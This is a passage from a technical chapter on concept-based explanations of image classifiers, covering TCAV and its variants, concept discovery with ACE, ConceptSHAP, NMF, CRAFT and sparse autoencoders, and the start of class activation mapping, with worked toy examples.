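Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to address the second question. The method combines a probe for a concept with the gradient of a class's logit.

The user collects images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. If the layer is convolutional, the program flattens the grids of all its channels into one long list of numbers, *a*.

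It then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by its weight in *v*, then adds up the products and a constant *b* to get *v*·*a* + *b*. It assigns the label "striped" if the result is positive. The boundary is the flat surface where the result is zero. For any two points *a*₁ and *a*₂ on that surface, *v*·(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0, so *v* is at right angles to the surface. Moving along *v* is therefore the shortest way from the random side to the striped side. The concept activation vector (CAV) is *v* scaled to length 1.

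The next step measures how the class responds to movement in that direction. Let *h*ₖ(*a*) be the logit of class *k* as a function of the layer's activations. Adding a tiny step *εv* to the activations changes the logit by *h*ₖ(*a* + *εv*) − *h*ₖ(*a*). Dividing this change by *ε* and letting *ε* shrink to zero gives the directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*)·*v*

Here ∇*h*ₖ(*a*) is the gradient of the logit for image *x*, with one number per activation. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a little more of the concept would raise the logit for that image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive, so it runs from 0 to 1.

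Any set of pictures yields a direction, even a random set, so the method needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each against a new batch of random images. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the score they expect from a meaningless direction. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) instead compare the concept's average score with that of CAVs trained on random images. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test eliminated it.

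When concepts are closely related, the user can also train the classifier to separate one concept from another. For stripes, Kim and colleagues replaced the random images with dotted and meshed textures, so the resulting direction represents what distinguishes stripes from other patterns.

### TCAV on the toy layer

Suppose most of the user's striped photographs show animals in fields. On the toy layer's averages for stripes, legs and grass, the linear classifier might return the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its length is 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The gradient of each logit is that class's list of weights, so the sensitivities are:

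- zebra: 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9
- horse: 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.5

The TCAV score for "stripes" is therefore 1 for zebra and 0 for horse. This calculation needs no images because a weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere. Every zebra photograph has a sensitivity of 1.9, and for any class the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity must be either 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV* for any layer that only a linear step separates from the logits, which is usually the case for the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet. In earlier layers the gradient depends on which ReLUs are active, so it can differ between images and the score can fall between 0 and 1.

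Based on this result, Aslam and colleagues compute the score at the last layer, where it takes a single multiplication of two lists, and use it as an estimate for the few layers before. In most cases, the estimate differed from the scores at those layers by less than 0.25 on average. A difference of up to 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so the estimate is better suited to quick screening than to close comparison of concepts.

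The score also does not reflect the size of the effect. The direction for pure grass, (0, 0, 1), has a sensitivity of 0.5 for zebra, about a quarter of the 1.9 for the mixed direction, but both get a score of 1. Grass also has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a score of 1 for horse. Since grass does not affect the choice between the two classes, the score does not measure a concept's influence on the decision.

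The score is also unstable when the sensitivity is near zero. For example, the concept "legs on bare ground" raises the legs channel and lowers the grass channel. If one batch of random images gives the direction (0, 0.45, −0.89), the sensitivity for zebra is 0.005 and the score is 1. If the next batch gives (0, 0.44, −0.90), the sensitivity is −0.01 and the score is 0. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all if some images have zero sensitivity, but averaging over repeated runs does reduce it.

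*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) repairs both faults by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. Each image contributes Φ(*αS*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and *α* sets its steepness. The curve rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With *α* = 1, the toy layer's zebra scores become 0.97 for the mixed direction, 0.69 for grass and 0.50 for both versions of "legs on bare ground".

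### A test with a known answer

When applied to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, TCAV gave high scores to red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells. It also rated the concept "female" as highly relevant to the class "apron". In a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. This was consistent with the known fault that the classifier often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance for grade 1.

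Most of these findings are persuasive because they match what people already believed, which is evidence of plausibility. To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues built classifiers for which they could independently estimate the right explanation. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. With no noise, the caption always named the class. At a noise level of 30 percent, each caption had a 30 percent chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. They trained four networks at different noise levels from 0 to 100 percent. Each network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

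The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. High accuracy meant that the network could rely on the picture. They then trained one CAV on pictures of the class and another on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracy.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in all four. For cucumbers, the networks differed. Accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, as expected if networks rely more on the picture when captions are unreliable, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose with it. The cucumber result is more informative, because a method that always gave the picture concept a high score would have passed the cab test. Heatmaps of the same networks conveyed the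 answer much less well. People who were shown them identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This is evidence that TCAV can track what a classifier relies on, but the test was easy because a printed word and a whole photograph are much simpler to tell apart than, for example, two kinds of lesion. It also covered only four networks, and Kim and colleagues plotted the scores for two classes without calculating how closely they matched the accuracy. Accuracy without captions doesn't fully show whether a network uses them, since a network that can classify images without captions may still use them when they are present.

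### Separating a concept and pointing at it

TCAV's linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of images, and the direction that separates them best may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose stripes raise the toy layer's stripes average by 1 and affect nothing else, but bright photographs raise the stripes and grass averages by the same random amount. Subtracting the grass average from the stripes average detects stripes best because it cancels out the brightness. The classifier's direction is therefore about (0.71, 0, −0.71), although the true direction is (1, 0, 0). For a class "street" whose only weight is −1 on grass, the classifier's direction gives a sensitivity of 0.71 and a TCAV score of 1, so stripes appear to increase the "street" output when they have no effect on it.

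The simplest remedy is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. With enough images the brightness averages out, and the result in this example is (1, 0, 0). Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive it from a more general method, Pattern-CAV. The usual linear classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Pattern-CAV reverses this and predicts each activation from the label, which gives

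*v* = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

where *t* is the label. For yes-or-no labels, this formula points in the same direction as the difference of means. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the images instead of the random ones, which also gives the same direction once the vector has length 1. Because nothing needs training, such methods are fast. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of 46 times.

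Pahde and colleagues compared methods for finding a concept's direction in cases where they knew the true direction. To find the true direction, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp added to photographs of skin lesions, and measured how the activations changed. Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the usual classifier was in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three sets of images. They also trained networks on computer-drawn birds, where a single part such as the beak or wing defined each class, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, Pattern-CAV reached the maximum distance from 0.5, unlike the classifier-based directions. On ResNet-18, every method reached it, possibly because of the all-or-nothing effect at a linear last layer, where any direction would reach it.

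A more practical test used the directions to remove a shortcut. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes retraining a classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to a chosen direction. Before retraining, a heatmap method attributed 62 percent of VGG16's evidence to the timestamp. Retraining reduced this share to between 54 and 60 percent with classifier-based directions, and to 26 percent with Pattern-CAV. On ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, however, no direction changed the timestamp's share by more than three percentage points.

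In tests on four architectures, Aslam and colleagues found that Pattern-CAV also makes TCAV scores more stable. It is worse at deciding whether an image contains a concept, which is what the usual classifier learns to do. It also cannot correct a biased set of examples. If striped photographs contain more grass on average, the difference of means will include grass, much like the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). Ordinary probes have the same weakness. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) argue that these probes are more likely to capture correlated features than the intended concept alone.

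### Concepts that come in degrees

Many medical concepts are measurements, unlike stripes, which are either present or absent. Pathologists who grade breast cancer consider the size and irregularity of the cell nuclei, and dividing the images into "large nuclei" and "others" would discard most of that information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replace TCAV's concept classifier with a regression. They measure the concept in each image and use least squares to find the vector *v* for which *v*·*a* best predicts the measurement. If the concept is nuclear size, *v* points towards larger nuclei. As in TCAV, the sensitivity is the derivative along *v*.

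They also replace the TCAV score with one that takes more account of the sensitivities' values:

*Br* = *R*² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

*R*² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, so the score shrinks when the layer barely encodes the concept. A final step divides all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the strongest concept gets 1 or −1. *Br* measures how consistent an effect is across images, not its raw size. If every sensitivity doubled, the mean and the standard deviation would both double and the score would stay the same.

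Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-101 that distinguishes tumour from healthy tissue, using 300 patches of breast tissue with outlined nuclei. Contrast within the nuclei pushed the classifier towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a *Br* of 0.25. A texture measure called correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, pushed it the other way, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a *Br* of −1. The method helped most with a poorly encoded concept, the Euler number, which is the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes. Its regression was so unstable that the direction may have been random. TCAV still gave it a p-value of 0.01, which would usually count as significant, whereas *Br* gave it 1.0.

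### Concepts without a single direction

All these methods assume that one direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, show why this may fail even in a layer where every class is easy to separate. Suppose a classifier's last layer places four animals at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear head can recognise every class. But no straight line separates the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the plain ones, lions and cows. The difference of means also fails, because both groups average (0, 0) and a difference of zero has no direction.

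The layer still separates striped animals from plain ones, in four clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can have several parts. They use a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are. A new point can be assigned to either the concept examples or the others, depending on which group it is closer to on average. In practice, they train a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which needs to store fewer examples. A curved boundary has no single normal vector, so they also drop the gradient. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region.

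They compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class's images that people had labelled with the concept. On handwritten digits, with concepts such as loops and vertical lines, the correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. For instance, TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

The comparison favours TCAR, however, because both TCAR and the human labels measure how often a concept occurs in a class. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept raises the class's logit, and a concept can be common in a class without doing so. If every zebra photograph in the toy example contained grass, grass would have a TCAR score of 1 for zebra even if the head's weight on grass were zero. Regions are a better way to find out whether a layer represents a concept, but without the gradient they do not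 show whether the classifier uses it.

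## The view that concepts should be discovered from the activations

### The case for discovery

TCAV and TCAR can score only the concepts that a user thinks to test, so they may miss one that the classifier relies on but nobody suspects. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) used an algorithm to find the concepts instead. When Inception-V3 recognised basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. A person choosing the concepts would probably have collected pictures of balls, hoops and courts. The researchers looked through 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

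Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) give an even less predictable case in *CRAFT*. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Their algorithm traced the mistake mainly to two concepts, which they describe as dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow, so the trousers of the spacesuit counted as evidence for a shovel. A researcher choosing concepts in advance would probably not have thought to test for ski pants.

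Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that any fixed vocabulary of concepts can bias an explanation and miss part of what the model computes. A user who tests ten concepts and gets ten high scores still doesn't know whether an eleventh matters more. Discovery methods start from the activations, so they can at least measure how much of the activations their concepts leave out. However, the patterns they find may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

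### ACE: segment, cluster, score

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, explains one class at a time. It cuts about 50 images of the class into segments of similar colour. It does this three times for each image, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, because large segments tend to capture objects and small ones textures.

ACE then enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It groups these activations with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments form a group. ACE discards outliers, such as a patch of grass from a single photograph. TCAV then uses each group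 as a set of concept images and scores that concept's importance to the class. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle scored high but the asphalt did not.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. When they showed 30 people six segments, one of them from a different concept, the participants found the odd one out 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for hand-labelled concepts. This shows that the groups look coherent, which is a matter of plausibility. The researchers also tested the classifier itself by pasting segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, Inception-V3 gave the correct label to more than 80 percent of these collages. Scattered pieces of zebra skin were enough for it to predict "zebra", so for some classes the network's prediction hardly depends on how the parts are arranged.

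ACE has weaknesses at each step. A small segment stretched to full size looks unlike anything in the training data, so its activations may differ from those it produces inside a photograph. Each segment can belong to only one concept. ACE also discards outliers without recording what they contributed, so users cannot determine how much of the prediction the remaining concepts explain.

### ConceptSHAP and completeness

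Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, made that missing quantity the centre of their method, ConceptSHAP. They measure how well the classifier can still work when it receives only the concepts:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (classifier's accuracy − chance accuracy)

The method computes concept scores by taking the dot product of the activations at each position in the layer's grid with each concept's direction, then setting small results to zero. A small trained network converts the scores back into activations for the layer, and the rest of the classifier makes its prediction from those. Suppose a classifier with 50 classes has an accuracy of 90 percent, where chance is 2 percent. If the concept scores alone give an accuracy of 79 percent, completeness is (79 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about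 0.88.

A set of concepts can have zero completeness even when only one necessary concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with an exclusive-or classifier, which outputs yes when an image contains either stripes or wheels but not both. If each is present in half the images, knowing only whether an image has stripes leaves both answers equally likely, so stripes alone have a completeness of 0, while stripes and wheels together have a completeness of 1. TCAV can miss both concepts, because adding stripes raises the score of an image without wheels and lowers the score of an image with them.

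ConceptSHAP searches for directions that give high completeness, rewarding each direction for lying close to the image patches that match it best and penalising directions that resemble each other. It then divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A concept's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. If concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0.5, concept 2 alone 0.3 and both together 0.9, concept 1 adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Its share is the average, 0.55, and concept 2 gets the remaining 0.35. In the case of stripes and wheels, each gets 0.5.

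Yeh and colleagues tested the method on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. People looked at the patches closest to each discovered direction and tried to identify those five shapes. They identified all five with ConceptSHAP, but on average only 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, classified by Inception-V3, the method found concepts that several classes share, such as a grass texture that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. ACE treats each class separately, so it would not show that these classes share the texture.

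### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Another family of methods treats discovery as compression. Collect the activations in a table *A*, with one row per image patch and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table by multiplying two smaller ones. *W* contains a direction for each concept, and *U* records how much of each concept every patch contains. The algorithm chooses them to minimise

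½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*

where the double bars mean that one squares every entry of the difference and adds up the results. The following example uses the channels of the toy layer on a new image, with two concepts.

| Patch | Stripes | Legs | Grass | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
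| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Concept 1 has the direction (2, 1, 0) and might be called "striped legs". Concept 2 has the direction (0, 1, 3) and might be called "legs in grass". The bottom-right patch contains one unit of each, so its activations are (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). The two concepts reproduce the table exactly, but in a real layer, with hundreds of channels and thousands of patches, some error remains.

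The non-negativity constraint suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because a patch can only be a sum of concepts. PCA, which lacks this constraint, might describe a patch as two units of one pattern minus one unit of another, and it is hard to say what subtracting a pattern would look like in a photograph.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies NMF to the last convolutional layer. The method, ICE, needs no segments, because each position in the layer's grid already describes a patch of the image. It also needs no gradient estimate, because only averaging and a weighted sum follow that layer. With the toy head's zebra weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, a unit of striped legs adds 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 to the logit, and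 a unit of legs in grass adds 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The image contains on average 1 unit of striped legs and 0.5 units of legs in grass, so the concepts contribute 5 and 1.25. Their total of 6.25 is exactly the logit that the original channels give.

"Invertible" means that one can multiply *U* and *W* back together and run the rest of the classifier on the result. The change in the classifier's output shows how much the explanation lost. On ResNet-50, PCA lost the least, NMF slightly more, and k-means the most. The order changed when Zhang and colleagues asked people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts, with a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly.

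| Network and training data | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF's advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. NMF is therefore a compromise that is nearly as accurate as PCA and at least as readable as clustering.

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) in *TraNCE*. NMF starts from random values, so its concepts vary from run to run. It also represents activations as weighted sums of concepts, which they consider too simple for tasks such as telling similar species apart. They replace it with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the activations nonlinearly. The first objection applies wherever NMF is used. The second matters less at the last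 layer, where the classifier itself can only take a weighted sum.

### CRAFT: sub-concepts and importance

CRAFT, Fel and colleagues' method, also uses NMF but applies it to random crops of the images, averaging each channel over the crop. It selects images by the class the network predicted, even when the prediction is wrong, because an image misclassified as a shovel also shows what leads the network to predict that class.

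CRAFT's main addition is a way to break up concepts that make no sense to a person. The last layers have to separate the classes, so they tend to merge everything that belongs to one class, and a concept found there may mix several things. CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of such a concept and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer, where the parts may still be separate. In one example, it divides a concept for the class "parachute" into three sub-concepts. When Fel and colleagues showed people a crop alongside the group of crops for the original concept and the group for a sub-concept, people judged about 75 percent of the time that it fitted the sub-concept better. In an odd-one-out test, sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61 to 67 percent among laypeople and from 70 to 75 percent among machine-learning experts, though the experts' improvement could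 be chance.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with a measure from sensitivity analysis, the total Sobol index. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, records the class's logit *Y*, and repeats this many times. The importance of concept *i* is

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all the other multipliers)] / Var(*Y*)

This is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every multiplier except the concept's own were fixed. It includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others. In the toy example, the logit is 5*m*₁ + 1.25*m*₂, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the multipliers. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio of 5² to 1.25², so striped legs get an importance of 0.94 and legs in grass 0.06. TCAV would give both a score of 1. But the Sobol index exaggerates the difference, since legs in grass supply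 20 percent of the logit and get only 6 percent of the importance, so it is better for ranking concepts than for dividing the score among them.

On a ResNet-50, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class's logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. CRAFT can also trace the amount of a concept back to the pixels, producing a heatmap for each concept.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

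All the methods described so far represent each concept as a single direction. Suppose wheels activate two channels in proportions that vary with the viewing angle, (3, 1) from the side and (1, 3) from the front. Neither direction covers both views, so a method limited to single directions would need two concepts for wheels. Both views, and every mixture of them, lie in the plane that the two channels span.

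*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or higher-dimensional. To find these subspaces, MCD writes each patch's activations as a combination of the activations of as few other patches as possible. Patches from the same subspace can be built from one another, so MCD groups patches that appear in each other's combinations. It then applies PCA within each group to find the directions that span the subspace.

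MCD puts whatever lies outside all the concepts into a remainder, so the concepts and the remainder together account for the whole logit. In the first toy image, the channel averages were 1.5, 1 and 2, and the zebra logit was 5. Suppose MCD finds one concept, the plane spanned by the stripes and legs channels. The averages then split into (1.5, 1, 0) for the concept and (0, 0, 2) for the remainder. Multiplying these by the zebra weights gives 4 and 1, which add up to the logit.

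This completeness guarantee would hold for arbitrary subspaces too, because the remainder includes whatever they miss, so only the size of the remainder shows how much the concepts capture. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs far fewer concepts than direction-based methods to reach a given level of completeness. Some of that gain is automatic, because a concept with several dimensions covers more of the space than a single direction. Such a concept may also be harder to describe in a phrase.

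In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues criticise MCD because its concept regions follow the coarse grid of the last layer and so look like blocks that cut across objects. They also point out that nobody had measured whether people understood these regions. Their version, HU-MCD, returns to segments, now produced by the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and parts precisely. To avoid stretching a segment or surrounding it with grey, HU-MCD passes a mask through the layers along with the image and ignores activations that depend only on hidden pixels. It sets the number of concepts to the average number of segments per image, whereas earlier methods used an arbitrary number such as 10 or 25. Grobrügge and colleagues report that people find the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods, but Kumar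 and Ahuja conclude from their benchmark that many visually compelling discovery methods are not faithful.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

NMF describes a layer with fewer concepts than it has channels. Other work starts from the hypothesis that a layer contains more concepts than channels, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) called superposition. This would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), superposition can work when only a few of the concepts are active at a time.

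For example, suppose a layer has two channels, and "cat" has the direction (1, 0), "car" (0, 1) and "fence" (0.71, 0.71). The first channel responds to both cats and fences, so labelling it "cat" would be misleading. If each image contains only one of the three concepts, the ratio of the two activations identifies it. But if concepts can appear together, activations of (1.42, 1.42) could mean 2 units of fence, or 1.42 units each of cat and car. The layer can therefore represent all three concepts reliably only if cats and cars rarely appear together.

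A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns the layer's activations *x* into a long list of non-negative numbers *f*, often several times as long as the number of channels. Its decoder rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant and each *d*ᵢ is a direction in a learned dictionary. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

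The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many entries, and *λ* sets the strength of this penalty. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening every *d*ᵢ. In the example, both readings rebuild (1.42, 1.42) correctly, but the penalty is 2*λ* for "fence" and 2.84*λ* for "cat and car", so training favours "fence". Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest entries.

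### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 was a natural convolutional network to try SAEs on, because Olah's group had already examined every neuron in its first five layers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on those layers, with two to eight times as many dictionary features as channels.

The known curve detectors leave gaps at angles where no neuron responds to a curve. The SAE found features that closely matched the known detectors and others that filled several of the gaps. Gorton tested both kinds of feature on artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as earlier researchers had tested the neurons. The layer therefore encoded curves that nobody could find by examining one channel at a time.

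SAEs also split some neurons with mixed meanings into separate features. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and its activity came mainly from three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was an error and trained two more SAEs with a higher *λ*. That feature grew weaker and the other two grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that which features a layer appears to contain depends partly on the researcher's choice of *λ*.

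Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples. These show what makes the features respond, but not whether later layers use them. Gorton also corrected one of the work's assumptions. InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches, and to save computing time Gorton had trained the SAE for the curve layer on only the 5 by 5 branch. In an SAE trained on the whole layer, even the most specialised feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in that branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports examples of superposition across layers.

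### Do two runs find the same concepts?

Researchers have since applied SAEs mostly to larger vision models, many of them transformers. One problem is that two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. If a concept appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to argue that the concept belongs to the classifier.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses this by restricting where dictionary directions can lie. In an ordinary SAE, directions can point anywhere, including places where the model never produces activations. An archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Across several large vision models, this made the dictionaries more similar between runs without reducing the accuracy of the rebuilt activations.

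*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the improvement is an artefact of how the runs start and how researchers compare them. The archetypal SAE starts with each direction on one of the reference points. When two runs share the same reference points, their dictionaries are identical before training, so their similarity afterwards is partly left over from the start. This is a strong objection, because agreement between runs is meant to show that independent searches found the same concepts.

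Costa and colleagues also point out that an ordinary SAE chooses all its entries in one step, which works best when the dictionary's directions are nearly at right angles, and that the directions of related concepts often aren't. In the two-channel example, pure "fence" activations of (1.42, 1.42) overlap with "cat" and "car" by 1.42 each, so an encoder that relied on overlap alone would select all three. Their alternative selects the best match, subtracts it, then repeats this on what is left. It would choose "fence" first, with an overlap of 2, and subtracting it would leave nothing. They tested this method on images of handwritten digits rather than a classifier's activations, and it rebuilt the images more accurately than four standard SAEs with the same number of active entries.

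### Comparing SAE features with human labels

A dictionary entry may also not match anything a person would recognise. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using SAEs trained on the outputs of two large models, CLIP and the transformer DINOv2. For each labelled attribute, such as a striped belly, they found the small set of entries whose combined activity best predicted the label. They allowed several entries because SAEs often split one concept, for example into striped bellies on different kinds of bird.

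An entry can match a label just because the two often occur together, so Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. If a bird's plain belly becomes striped, the entries matched to "striped belly" should switch on and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the image pairs. More entries give more chances for a coincidental match, and they recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They also found that the existing scores they examined could not reliably distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights.

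A related problem is how to connect parts to wholes, which CRAFT approached through earlier layers. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) trains one SAE on a CLIP transformer's image patches and another on its description of the whole image, then learns a sparse set of links between the two SAEs' entries. It compares these links with human annotations of which parts belong to which kinds of object, such as wings to birds. With the better of two SAE types, the links achieved an F1 score (which combines the share of links that are correct with the share of true links found) of 0.89. Counting which entries occur together achieved 0.71.

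Some kinds of SAE may be unable to pick out certain concepts, whatever their size. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove conditions under which a concept can be picked out by SAEs that use a ReLU, where each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. The theorems imply that, in the square of animals from the previous section, no single entry can pick out the striped animals, because they occupy two opposite corners. Two entries can, if "striped" means that both are active, because together they mark out a band along the diagonal from tigers to zebras. But if another plain animal lay at the centre of the square, every such band would include it, and adding more entries would not help.

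## The view that the class score should be traced back through the layers

### Starting from one decision

Methods that use concept directions or discovered concepts first describe a layer, then measure how important each concept is to a class. The methods in this section start with one class score for one image and trace it back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the activations that produced it.

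This view is attractive because it ties every part of the explanation to the output. Information that a probe can read but the later layers do not use should get no share of the score. The shares are in the same units as the score, so if they add up to the zebra logit of 5, the user knows that nothing is missing. The explanation is also specific to one image. A doctor with one patient's X-ray wants to know what produced this prediction, which may differ from what usually produces it. Most of these methods need no example images of a concept and no further training of the classifier.

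People can also test a classifier from outside by covering parts of the image and watching the score. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, object that this may show that the classifier relies on a strange region but not which layers or filters are responsible, so it does little to help repair the network. They also caution that attributing an output to its inputs does not establish causes. For instance, grass in the toy layer adds to the zebra logit without changing the probability of zebra.

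The earliest gradient heatmaps trace the class score back to the pixels and show the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour values. Two variants, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, also discard negative values on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. But *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) reports that later work showed both variants partly reconstruct the input image, so some of that clarity has little to do with the class. Other methods avoid the noise of pixel-level heatmaps by stopping at the last convolutional layer, whose grid still roughly preserves positions in the image.

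### Class activation mapping

In the toy head, the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages. The order of the two steps does not matter, so one can apply the weights in each cell first and average over the cells afterwards:

logit = Σₖ *w*ₖ × mean(*A*ₖ) = mean over cells of Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(cell)

Here *A*ₖ is the grid of channel *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight for the class. The sum on the right gives one number per cell, and these numbers form the class activation map (CAM).

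| Cell | Stripes × 2 | Legs × 1 | Grass × 0.5 | Zebra map | Horse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
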